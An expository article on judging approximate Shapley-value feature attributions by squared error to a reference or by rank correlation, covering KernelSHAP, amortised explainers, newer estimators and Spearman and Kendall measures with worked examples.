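# Judging feature attributions by squared error to a reference or by rank correlation

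## Feature attributions and the references they are compared with

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score. If a model reads twelve facts about a person and predicts an income above $50,000, the attribution is a list of twelve numbers. Each number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it, and its magnitude is the size of the effect. These attributions are local, meaning that they concern a single prediction, so the same feature may get a different score for another person. Exact scores take a lot of computation for most models, so researchers have built many approximations that take less. They commonly judge an approximation by computing a more computationally demanding attribution for the same prediction, as a reference, and measuring how far apart the two are. They disagree about how to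 measure that distance and about whether the reference is a suitable standard.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, give the example of a Yelp reviewer who calls a pizzeria better than most chains, likes the crisp crust, and finds it "not amazing on the cheese". A language model classifying reviews as positive or negative labelled this one negative. The features are the pieces of text in the review, and the attribution shows which of them pushed the model towards its label. An attribution method that needs a lot of computation gave weight to "not amazing". A method that needs less missed that phrase and flagged "Better than" instead, so anyone who saw only the second attribution would be misled about why the model chose its label.

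We can read such scores directly from a model only if it is linear. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so each feature contributes exactly its coefficient times its value to the prediction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) starts from this case. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has no coefficient that belongs to one feature alone. In the pizza review, the effect of "amazing" depends on the "not" in front of it, so scoring "amazing" requires deciding how much of their joint effect to assign to it.

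### Faithfulness and agreement with a reference

People usually want an attribution to be faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Many papers, including *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), call this "fidelity". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) records a narrower use of "fidelity", for an explanation that is itself a small model that can make decisions, such as a decision tree. Its fidelity is the rate at which it reproduces the original model's decisions.

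An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Lenders in the United States face a similar problem, because they must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

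Comparing an attribution that takes little compute with a reference that takes much more measures how closely their scores match. It does not directly measure faithfulness, which is whether the scores describe the model. An attribution can match its reference closely and still mislead if the reference misleads. Once both sets of scores exist, comparing them requires no further runs of the model, whereas testing faithfulness requires deciding what the scores imply about the model's outputs and then checking those outputs. This is difficult because a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

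### The Shapley value

The reference in these comparisons is usually a set of Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953 as a rule for dividing what a group of players earn together. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's fair share is the increase in profit when they join, averaged over the groups they might join.

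To treat a model as a game of this kind, a researcher has to choose a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the absent features need replacement values. The simplest option is to replace each absent feature with a fixed value called a baseline, such as zero or the feature's average in the data. Another option is to draw many replacement values from the data and average the model's outputs.

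The choice of baseline can change the scores a good deal. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a linear model uses a man's height, weight and gender, and the baseline is zero for every feature. If "male" is coded as 0, gender gets a score of 0, but if it is coded as 1, gender gets −10, although the model and the man are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a simpler example, a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a score of 0.5. Against a baseline of (1, 0), only the second input differs from the baseline, so the scores are 0 and 1. Grading one of these attributions against the other would give a large error, though neither contains a mistake. Researchers have long disagreed about which value function is right.

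With the value function fixed, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average effect on the output over all the orders in which features can join.

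For example, suppose a model has two features, and its output is 0 with neither present, 0.2 with only the first, 0.1 with only the second, and 0.6 with both. The features can be added in two orders.

| Order of joining | First feature adds | Second feature adds |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Second, then first | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

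On their own, the features change the output by 0.2 and 0.1. Together they change it by 0.6, so 0.3 appears only when both are present. The Shapley value splits this surplus equally, which gives the features scores of 0.35 and 0.25. These scores add up to the whole change in output between no features and all of them. Shapley values always do this, which is called the efficiency property. In any order, the steps from the empty set to the full set add up to the total change, so the averages of each feature's steps over all orders also add up to it.

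The Shapley value is the only way of scoring features that satisfies efficiency and three other conditions: interchangeable features get equal scores (symmetry), a feature that never changes the output gets zero (dummy), and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their scores (linearity). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought a closely related uniqueness result to model explanation under the name SHAP, and much of the Shapley value's standing as a reference comes from that paper. The result holds for a given value function but does not determine which value function to use.

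### Exact and converged scores

The formula needs the model's output for every set of features, and d features have 2^d sets. Twelve features need 4,096 outputs. Sarpong and Commey put the limit of exact computation at roughly 20 features, which need about a million. A news-article dataset that often appears in this research has 58 features, or about 3 × 10^17 sets, and an image cut into 196 patches has about 10^59. If each output is an average over many replacement values, the computation takes even more model calls, because each replacement needs its own. Tree models are the main exception, because the TreeSHAP algorithm uses their structure to compute exact values without going through all the sets.

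When researchers can enumerate every set, they run the model on each one, take the differences, and compute the weighted average. Otherwise, they run a sampling method until the scores hardly change and treat the result as exact. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) did this with a million samples for each image.

### Sampling

Permutation sampling follows the definition directly. It draws a random order of the features, starts with all of them absent, and adds them one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this with new orders and averages each feature's changes. With m orders, this takes about m × d model calls. In the two-feature game, a single draw gives either (0.2, 0.4) or (0.5, 0.1). Each pair sums to 0.6, but neither is correct, and the first ranks the two features in the wrong order. The average over many draws converges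 to (0.35, 0.25), and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets to the same place by regression. It samples sets of features, runs the model on each, and looks for the d scores that best predict the outputs, where the prediction for a set is the output with no features plus the scores of the features in the set. The fit minimises squared error with the weight

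(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

for each set S, where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets count most. The fit must also reproduce the outputs for the empty set and the full set exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the regression covers all the sets, its solution is the Shapley values. The two-feature game shows why this is believable. The regression wants a first score near 0.2 and a second near 0.1, with equal weight on each, but the two have to add up to 0.6. The least-squares answer shares the missing 0.3 equally, which gives 0.35 and 0.25 again. In practice KernelSHAP sees only a sample of the sets, and its error falls as the sample grows.

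LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is an older method related to KernelSHAP. It also switches features off in random combinations, runs the model on the altered inputs, and fits a linear model whose coefficients become the scores. The fit gives the most weight to the altered inputs closest to the original, and a penalty keeps the linear model simple. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights and penalty are heuristic choices and do not recover the Shapley values. LIME's scores also need not add up to the change in output. A fully converged LIME attribution is therefore a different target from a fully converged KernelSHAP attribution.

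Most sampling methods fix their plan before running the model. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new set based on the outputs so far. An earlier method of this type, ShaplEIG, saved many model calls but took so long to choose sets that it was practical only for very slow models. ShapleyOG cuts that overhead by up to three orders of magnitude. At equal total computing time, it beats the best fixed-plan estimators when a model call takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls are enough.

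### Amortised explainers

An amortised explainer is a second model, usually a neural network, trained to predict an input's whole attribution in one pass. This moves the heavy computation into a training phase. Producing a large set of exact attributions to train on would take too much computation, but there are at least two ways to avoid needing them.

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to predict attributions without using attributions as training labels. Each training step draws an input, a class and a random set of features. The network predicts a score for every feature, and the training procedure compares the sum of the scores in the set with how far the original model's output moves when only those features are present. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. This is KernelSHAP's regression, fitted over a whole dataset. With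 enough data and a flexible enough network, the best solution gives the exact Shapley values. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to come as close to the converged values as FastSHAP did in a single pass.

Covert and colleagues train the network on noisy labels from short sampling runs. They show that noise that averages to zero only slows training, whereas a systematic bias in the labels makes the network learn the wrong function. They tested this on images divided into 196 patches, with labels from as few as 512 KernelSHAP samples. The network's predictions were closer to the million-sample reference than its training labels were, and about as close as KernelSHAP gets with 10,000 to 40,000 samples.

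### Setting up the comparison

This kind of evaluation compares an attribution that takes little compute with a reference attribution for the same prediction, using a function that reduces the two lists of scores to one number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report both mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between the scores, and Spearman correlation, which correlates the features' ranks. The reference has to explain the same output of the same model and use the same value function. Otherwise the number mixes the error of the approximation with a difference in what the two attributions measure, as in the multiplication example with its two baselines.

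References take so long to compute that they limit how much anyone can test. For this reason, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 4,000 examples from each of their four datasets. Their references for the Yelp reviews took 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about 18 seconds per review if the work covered all 4,000. They ran KernelSHAP until it converged for the tabular datasets, but for the reviews they stopped at a fixed number of model calls, roughly 8,000 each. Those calls cover a tiny fraction of the possible sets of words, so some of the difference between a quickly computed attribution and its reference may be error in the reference.

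## The case for mean squared error to a reference

Most researchers who build faster estimators of Shapley values treat the reference as the definition of what they are estimating. The model, the input and the value function together determine exactly one Shapley value for each feature, and a good estimate is close to that value. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, aim to estimate all the Shapley values of a given game from a limited number of evaluated sets, with the smallest possible mean squared error (MSE). Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, estimate the Shapley values for whichever value function the user supplies. Someone who finds exact Shapley values unhelpful has a reason to choose another value function or another kind of attribution, but no reason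 to prefer a less accurate estimate of them.

For a model with d features, write φᵢ for the reference score of feature i and aᵢ for the score under test. Three measures of error are common:

MSE = (1/d) Σ (aᵢ − φᵢ)²

mean absolute error = (1/d) Σ |aᵢ − φᵢ|

relative squared error = Σ (aᵢ − φᵢ)² / Σ φᵢ²

The model from earlier outputs 0 with no features, 0.2 with only the first, 0.1 with only the second and 0.6 with both. Its Shapley values are 0.35 and 0.25. The table gives the errors of four other attributions for this model.

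| Attribution | Scores | MSE | Mean absolute error | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order, first feature first | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.0225 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Each feature's effect on its own | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.0225 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Equal shares of the total | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Zero for every feature | 0, 0 | 0.0925 | 0.30 | 1 |

Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total. Errors of 0.2 and 0 have the same mean absolute error as two errors of 0.1, but twice the MSE.

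### Bias and variance

An estimator that samples at random gives a different attribution each time it runs, so Pelegrina and colleagues define its MSE as an average over runs. For one feature, that average splits into two parts:

E[(aᵢ − φᵢ)²] = (E[aᵢ] − φᵢ)² + Var(aᵢ)

The mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The bias is the difference between the estimator's average estimate and the reference, and the variance measures the spread of its estimates around that average. This decomposition follows from writing the error as (aᵢ − E[aᵢ]) + (E[aᵢ] − φᵢ), squaring it and taking the expectation. The cross term disappears because the first bracket averages to zero.

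In the example, permutation sampling has no bias, and each order it draws gives an error of 0.15 in one direction or the other. Its MSE is therefore 0.0225/m after m orders, or 0.000225 after 100. Scoring each feature by the effect it has on its own always gives (0.2, 0.1). This has the same MSE as a single order, 0.0225, but all of it is bias, so extra model calls do not reduce it.

MSE puts bias and noise on one scale, which helps when reducing one increases the other. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, using data pooled from several clinical centres. They estimated how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole population. Some centres never record certain features, and an estimate from the one centre with complete records is noisy. Filling in the missing values makes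 more data usable but biases the scores, and in the clinical data this could raise the MSE above that of the single-centre estimate.

### Squared error in the Shapley regression

Squared error is also directly linked to the regression behind KernelSHAP. A result of Musco and Witter implies that, for any attribution whose scores have the right total, the regression loss exceeds its minimum by exactly the attribution's MSE, provided KernelSHAP's weights are taken without their constant factor d − 1. The loss is quadratic and the Shapley values minimise it, so the excess depends only on how the attribution's scores differ from the Shapley values. Musco and Witter show that the excess grows equally fast in every direction that keeps the total fixed.

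This holds in the two-feature model. The only sets in the regression are the two single features, each with weight 1/2. At the Shapley values the loss is ½(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.0225. At (0.2, 0.4) it is ½(0² + 0.3²) = 0.045. The difference is 0.0225, the MSE in the table. A proof that a method gets near the minimum loss therefore also limits its MSE, without requiring any exact Shapley values to be computed. Mean absolute error is not linked to the regression in this way.

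### Training on noisy labels

Squared error is also useful for training amortised explainers, because the number that minimises average squared error to a set of random labels is their mean. In the example, a single random order gives the first feature 0.2 half the time and 0.5 half the time. The average squared error to those labels is smallest at 0.35, the Shapley value. The average absolute error is the same for every number from 0.2 to 0.5, so minimising it would not identify the Shapley value.

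Covert and colleagues rely on this when they train a network on noisy labels. Each training input has only one label, so the averaging happens across similar inputs. Let L be the network's expected squared error to the exact attributions and L̃ its expected squared error to the noisy labels. N, the noise, is the average squared distance of the labels from their own mean. B, the bias, is the average squared distance from that mean to the exact attribution. Covert and colleagues prove that

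(√(L̃ − N) − √B)² ≤ L ≤ (√(L̃ − N) + √B)²

Here L̃ − N is the average squared distance from the network's predictions to the mean labels. The mean labels are a distance √B from the exact attributions, so by the triangle inequality, the predictions' distance to the exact attributions differs from their distance to the mean labels by at most √B.

Two ways of labelling the two-feature model give equally inaccurate labels, but only one trains the network towards the wrong scores. The figures here are twice the MSE because Covert and colleagues sum squared errors over features. Labels from single random orders have N = 0.045 and B = 0, so a network that fits them as well as possible has a training loss of 0.045 and a true error of zero. Labels that give each feature's effect on its own have N = 0 and B = 0.045, so a network that fits them perfectly has a training loss of zero and a true error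 of 0.045.

Noise in the labels still slows training. For a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, Covert and colleagues prove that the excess loss after T steps is at most a constant divided by T + 1, and that the constant grows with the noise. If noise dominates the constant, doubling the noise doubles the number of steps needed to guarantee the same excess loss. Their experiments on images fit the theory. Labels from KernelSHAP and permutation sampling worked well, while labels from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias, gave poor results. They also compared methods at equal computation, giving KernelSHAP 2,440 samples per image and the amortised method 2,257 plus training. The amortised predictions had lower error on datasets of 250 to 10,000 images.

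### Scoring against a noisy reference

The same reasoning applies when the noise is in the reference used for evaluation. Suppose the reference score is rᵢ = φᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is its error. Then

E[(aᵢ − rᵢ)²] = E[(aᵢ − φᵢ)²] − 2E[(aᵢ − φᵢ)eᵢ] + E[eᵢ²]

If the reference is unbiased and its errors are independent of those of the method under test, the middle term is zero. The last term does not depend on the method. A noisy reference therefore adds the same constant to every method's expected MSE, which changes neither the order of the methods nor the gaps between them.

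Error in the reference changes the ratios between scores. If two methods have true MSEs of 0.01 and 0.02 and the reference adds 0.03, their measured MSEs will be about 0.04 and 0.05, so a method with half the error of the other appears only 20% better. An evaluator can correct this by computing the reference twice with independent samples. The mean squared difference between the two versions is, on average, twice the added constant, so the evaluator can subtract half of it from every score. The identity holds only on average, so on a small test set the middle term will not be exactly zero and could reverse the order of two close methods.

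Absolute error lacks this property. Suppose the exact score is 0 and the reference is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Estimates of 0 and 0.5 both have an expected absolute error of 1, even though only the first is correct. Their expected squared errors are 1 and 1.25, a difference of 0.25, which is the same difference they would have if measured against the exact score.

The identity fails if the method and the reference share samples. For example, an evaluator might run permutation sampling for 10,000 orders to make a reference, then test the estimate that the same run had reached after 5,000. The estimate then uses half of the reference's orders, and the measured MSE is on average half the true one. With a reference from a separate run of 10,000 orders, the measured MSE would average one and a half times the true one, but comparisons would stay fair because the reference's error would add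 the same amount to every method's score.

A biased reference also breaks the identity, because methods with a similar bias get lower measured errors. Covert and colleagues' inequality then applies with the reference in place of the labels, and the true error could lie anywhere within the inequality's limits. KernelSHAP is a common source of references, and Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) point out in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that regression-based estimators like KernelSHAP are biased. Their bias shrinks as the number of samples grows, so it should matter little at a million samples and more at a few thousand.

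Exact references avoid the problem, but they restrict which models researchers can test. Many evaluations use tree models or networks with very few features. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verified SHAP* that results from such settings may not carry over to real neural networks. Their algorithm computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for a network's Shapley values. For each feature, it divides the sets of other features into groups, bounds how much the feature can change the output within each group, and adds up the weighted bounds. Splitting the groups further narrows the gap until the limits meet at the exact value. The method handles much larger problems than earlier exact methods for neural networks, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

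### Deciding which attributions to recompute

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use MSE to a reference to help decide which inputs need extra model calls. An amortised explainer gives good attributions for some inputs and bad ones for others, so they try to find the bad ones and make extra calls only for those. They tested this on four datasets: census records (Adult), news articles (News), Yelp reviews, and ToxiGen, whose texts a model classifies as toxic or not. They used half of each dataset's 4,000 examples for training, a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing. They report making 8,912 model calls per example for the text references in one place and 8,192 in another. The first figure is probably a slip, since 8,192 is a power of two.

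A user has no reference for a new input, so they can't compute the attribution's error and have to predict it. One approach trains 20 amortised explainers that differ only in their random seeds and measures how much their scores vary. A second trains a network to predict the squared error between the amortised attribution and a quickly sampled one. Both identified the worse attributions, and on the text data the second did almost as well as sorting the inputs by their actual errors. The table gives the average MSE for all inputs and for the half with the lowest predicted error.

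| Dataset | All inputs | Most reliable half | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.014 | 0.003 | 79% |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 22% |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 36% |
| ToxiGen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 78% |

For the remaining inputs, Monteiro Paes and colleagues mix the amortised attribution A with a sampled attribution M, as λA + (1 − λ)M. They choose λ to minimise squared error on calibration inputs with similar predicted error. They do not have exact references for this step either, so they use a second sampled attribution M′ and obtain

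λ = Σ ⟨M − M′, M − A⟩ / Σ ‖A − M‖²

where the angle brackets multiply two lists of scores feature by feature and add up the results. The substitution works for the reason given above. If M′ is unbiased and its errors are independent of those of A and M, it adds the same constant to the error for every λ, so the best λ stays where it was.

Mixing can give a lower MSE than either A or M alone. For example, if A and M have independent errors, M is unbiased, and their MSEs are 0.03 and 0.06, the best λ is 0.06/(0.03 + 0.06) = 2/3, and the mixture has an MSE of 0.02. On News and ToxiGen, the sampled attributions were worse than the amortised ones, so substituting them raised the MSE, but mixing the two lowered it. These gains are in squared error, and the attributions that were poor by squared error were not always the ones that were poor by Spearman correlation.

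News and ToxiGen have the same average MSE, 0.032, but their attributions may not be equally good. MSE has no fixed value for an uninformative attribution, so a reader needs a baseline. One baseline gives every feature a score of zero, and its MSE is the average squared reference score. Dividing an attribution's MSE by this baseline's MSE gives the relative squared error, where 1 means no better than zeros. Another baseline predicts the average reference score. Covert and colleagues scale one of their plots this way, for the related task of scoring training examples.

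The zero baseline can be too easy to beat. Because of the efficiency property, two model calls are enough to find the total of the Shapley values. Splitting that total equally gives (0.3, 0.3) in the two-feature model, with a relative squared error of only 0.03, although equal scores don't show which feature matters more. Dividing by the error of the equal split would be a stricter test. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), which gives squared-error bounds for a remainder term in KernelSHAP-type estimates, already removes the total by subtracting the mean from the Shapley values before analysing them.

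### Leverage SHAP and later estimators

Measuring squared error to exact values has produced a clear record of progress among estimators. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP changes how KernelSHAP samples sets of features. With 100 features, KernelSHAP draws sets of one feature about 25 times as often as sets of 50. Leverage SHAP picks a size, with every size equally likely, and then a random set of that size. These probabilities match the sets' leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each data point can influence a regression. Leverage SHAP also samples each set together with its complement, all the other features, and avoids drawing the same set twice.

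Musco and Witter prove that, for a fixed chance of failure, a number of model calls on the order of d log d + d/ε brings the regression loss within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum. Because the excess loss equals the MSE, the MSE is then at most ε times the minimum loss. They also express the guarantee as

Σ (aᵢ − φᵢ)² ≤ ε γ Σ φᵢ²

where γ measures how poorly a sum of separate feature effects fits the model's outputs. It is zero if the features do not interact. In their experiments, the error of every regression-based method grew with γ.

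Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's relative squared error was about 50% lower on average than that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library. The tests used tree models, for which TreeSHAP gives exact references. The gain varied a great deal between datasets. With ten model calls per feature, the mean error fell from 0.0030 to 0.0002 on California but only from 0.0071 to 0.0051 on NHANES. Much of the progress came before Leverage SHAP. On the Communities dataset, plain KernelSHAP had an error of 0.118, while the optimised version, which already used complements and avoided repeated sets, had an error of 0.023 and Leverage SHAP 0.014.

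Several estimators have since overtaken it. Witter and colleagues' method, Tree MSR, fits a tree model to the sampled outputs, computes that model's exact Shapley values, and corrects them using the tree model's prediction errors. It fits the trees on some samples and makes the correction with others, which keeps the result unbiased. With 40 model calls per feature, its average error was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few model calls, it does worse than KernelSHAP because the trees have too little data. The comparison may also favour Tree MSR, since for datasets with 30 or more features the model being explained was itself a collection of trees. But on the Adult dataset, where that model was a neural network, Tree MSR's error was still about 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

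Other work explains why sampling complements helps so much. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions between features to the KernelSHAP regression, and proves that with complements, plain KernelSHAP gives the same answer as a regression with all pairwise interactions. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) show more generally, in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, that Shapley values depend only on the differences between a set's output and its complement's. In the two-feature model, these differences are 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Half their sum is one Shapley value, 0.35, and half the gap between them is the other, 0.25. Their estimator, OddSHAP, models only these differences and includes the interactions that seem to matter most. At a budget of 10,000 calls, Leverage SHAP's error was 6 to 62 times as large as OddSHAP's on the datasets they plotted.

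Fumagalli and colleagues also compared many estimators on eight models at about 100 calls per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.50, followed by Tree MSR at 2.62 and Leverage SHAP at 3.25. Six of the models were trees. On the other two, neural networks that classify text and images, Tree MSR had the lowest error. An estimator that assumes no interactions among five or more features beat OddSHAP on several tree models but was far worse on both neural networks.

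The best estimator also depends on how many model calls can be made and how slow or expensive each one is. When each call was slow, Rundel and colleagues' ShapleyOG beat the fixed-plan estimators Leverage SHAP, Tree MSR and OddSHAP. *ShaplEIG* (2026) focuses on very small call budgets, which most benchmarks neglect but which are realistic for someone paying for each call to a large model. OddSHAP needs more than about ten calls per feature to model interactions, and with fewer its results are similar to those of Tree MSR or Leverage SHAP.

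### Averaging over inputs and datasets

Fumagalli and colleagues averaged ranks because the raw errors were on very different scales. Leverage SHAP's MSE was 0.75 on a crime dataset and 0.000035 on the image classifier, a ratio of more than 20,000. Part of such a gap can come from units alone. Expressing a model's output as a percentage instead of a proportion multiplies every Shapley value by 100 and the MSE by 10,000, without changing the quality of the attribution. A plain average over these eight models would mostly reflect the error on the crime dataset. Averaging ranks prevents that, but a method gets the same rank whether its error is slightly lower than the next method's or a hundred times lower.

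The same problem occurs within one dataset. If one input has scores ten times as large as another's, and the estimator has the same relative error on both, the first contributes 100 times as much to the average MSE. Covert and colleagues found that LIME scores were harder for networks to learn than Shapley values because the scale of LIME scores varies between inputs. The extra weight is reasonable for some purposes, since an error of 0.2 in a predicted probability matters more than an error of 0.002, but for others each person who receives an explanation should count equally.

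Relative squared error cancels the units and removes the advantage of inputs with large scores, but some datasets are still harder than others. In Witter and colleagues' comparison, the Bike Sharing dataset alone accounts for more than half of the average error of both Leverage SHAP and Tree MSR, so the 3.4-fold improvement depends heavily on it. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Tree MSR on the Real Estate dataset.

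Dividing by the size of the reference also creates a new problem, because an input whose reference scores are all close to zero can have a very large relative error. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), which studies Shapley values for causal models, shows how much a few bad cases can matter after normalising. At one low budget, Leverage SHAP had a mean relative error of 0.15 and a median of 0.0082. The regression-adjusted method of Witter and colleagues had a slightly lower median, 0.0079, but its mean was more than twice as high, at 0.35. Musco and Witter publish quartiles alongside their means, which lets readers see such cases. A median alone would hide them, since it would stay the same even if the worst tenth of the attributions became ten times worse.

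## The case for rank correlation

Rank correlation compares only the order in which two attributions place the features, so the units of the model's output have no effect on it. It also lies between −1 and 1 for every input, so a few inputs with large scores cannot dominate an average as they can with squared error. The main argument for it is that most people who use attributions want to know which features mattered most, which requires the right order but depends less on the exact scores. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives the example of a scientist whose model predicts disease risk from a patient's genes. The scientist will study the highest-scoring genes further, and doubling every score would not change which genes those are.

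### What practitioners compare

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewers asked them what counts as a disagreement.

| Difference between two attributions | Interviewees who mentioned it |
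|---|---|
| Different features at the top | 21 of 25 |
| Different signs for the top features | 19 of 25 |
| Different order among the top features | 18 of 25 |
| Different order for particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score | 16 of 25 |

They typically looked at the top five to ten features. All but one said that the scores themselves are not directly comparable between methods.

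That last answer has less bearing on the choice between squared error and rank correlation than it may seem to, because the interviewees had in mind methods that compute different quantities, such as LIME's regression coefficients and SHAP's Shapley values. A quick KernelSHAP run and a converged one estimate the same quantity, so their scores are comparable. The other answers support judging attributions by their top features, but in them the interviewees gave signs about as much weight as order, and many rank measures discard signs. The sample was small, and everyone in it already used these methods at work.

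### Spearman correlation

Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. Let Rᵢ be the rank of feature i in the attribution under test and Qᵢ its rank in the reference, with rank 1 for the highest score. If no two features tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)² / [d(d² − 1)]

where d is the number of features. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and a random order gives 0 on average.

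Tied features each get the average of the places they occupy, so two features that share second and third place both get 2.5. The short formula is then wrong, and the evaluator has to use the general one:

ρ = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Qᵢ − Q̄) / √[ Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Qᵢ − Q̄)² ]

where R̄ and Q̄ are the average ranks.

An evaluator also has to choose between ranking the signed scores and ranking their absolute values. The choice can change the ranks completely, as in this reference with four features:

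| Feature | Reference score | Rank by signed score | Rank by absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 3 |
| D | −0.05 | 3 | 4 |

Feature B has the largest effect on the output but ranks last by signed score. Suppose an attribution gets the other three scores right but gives B +0.50. Its Spearman correlation with the reference is 1 by absolute score and −0.2 by signed score. A reported Spearman correlation is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies whether features were ranked by absolute or signed score.

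Rank correlation is commonly computed on absolute scores because people usually see features listed by the size of their effect, but it then misses errors of direction. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one attribution and against it in another. Two such attributions could have a perfect Spearman correlation by absolute score. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows a pair of attributions with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 by absolute score but an ordinary correlation of −0.83 between the signed scores.

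### Kendall's tau and top-k agreement

Kendall's tau counts pairs of features. If C pairs are in the same order in both attributions and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / [d(d − 1)/2]

Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order, which Krishna and colleagues call pairwise rank agreement, is (1 + τ)/2. A common variant, τ_b, adjusts for ties by replacing the denominator with √[(P − T₁)(P − T₂)], where P is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two attributions.

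Spearman correlation squares the distance each feature moves, so it penalises one large displacement more than Kendall's tau does. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E. The order B, C, D, E, A moves A from first place to last, while C, B, A, E, D only rearranges features within the first three places and within the last two. Both orders reverse four of the ten pairs, so Kendall's tau is 0.2 for both. Spearman correlation is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

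Top-k agreement is the share of the k highest-ranked features in one attribution that are also among the k highest in the other. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of equal length must share two thirds of their features to reach an index of 0.5. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) describes the index as fairly coarse for this reason. Top-k agreement is coarse too, since it can take only six values when k = 5.

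Krishna and colleagues define stricter versions of top-k agreement that count a shared feature only if it also has the same sign, the same position, or both. Requiring the same position is severe, because if the fifth feature moves to the top and pushes the other four down one place, top-5 agreement stays at 1 but same-position agreement falls to 0. For a classifier of news articles, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 features had the same position in most pairs of methods. But on segments of images, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of the top features and put 85% in the same position. Krishna and colleagues also describe a softer version that gives partial credit for nearby positions.

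### Attributions on different scales

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, argue for Spearman correlation on absolute scores as the primary measure. People often see only a short ranked list of features, so changes in the scores that don't affect the ranks may not matter. The correlation is also easy to interpret because it always lies between −1 and 1. As an example, they compare two attributions against the correct scores (0.32, 0.20, 0.42). The first, (0.21, 0.10, 0.32), is about 0.1 too low throughout and has a Spearman correlation of 1. The second, (0.21, 0.30, 0.12), reverses the order and has a correlation of −1. The MSE is also lower for the first attribution (0.011 against 0.037), so the example does not show that squared error would mislead anyone.

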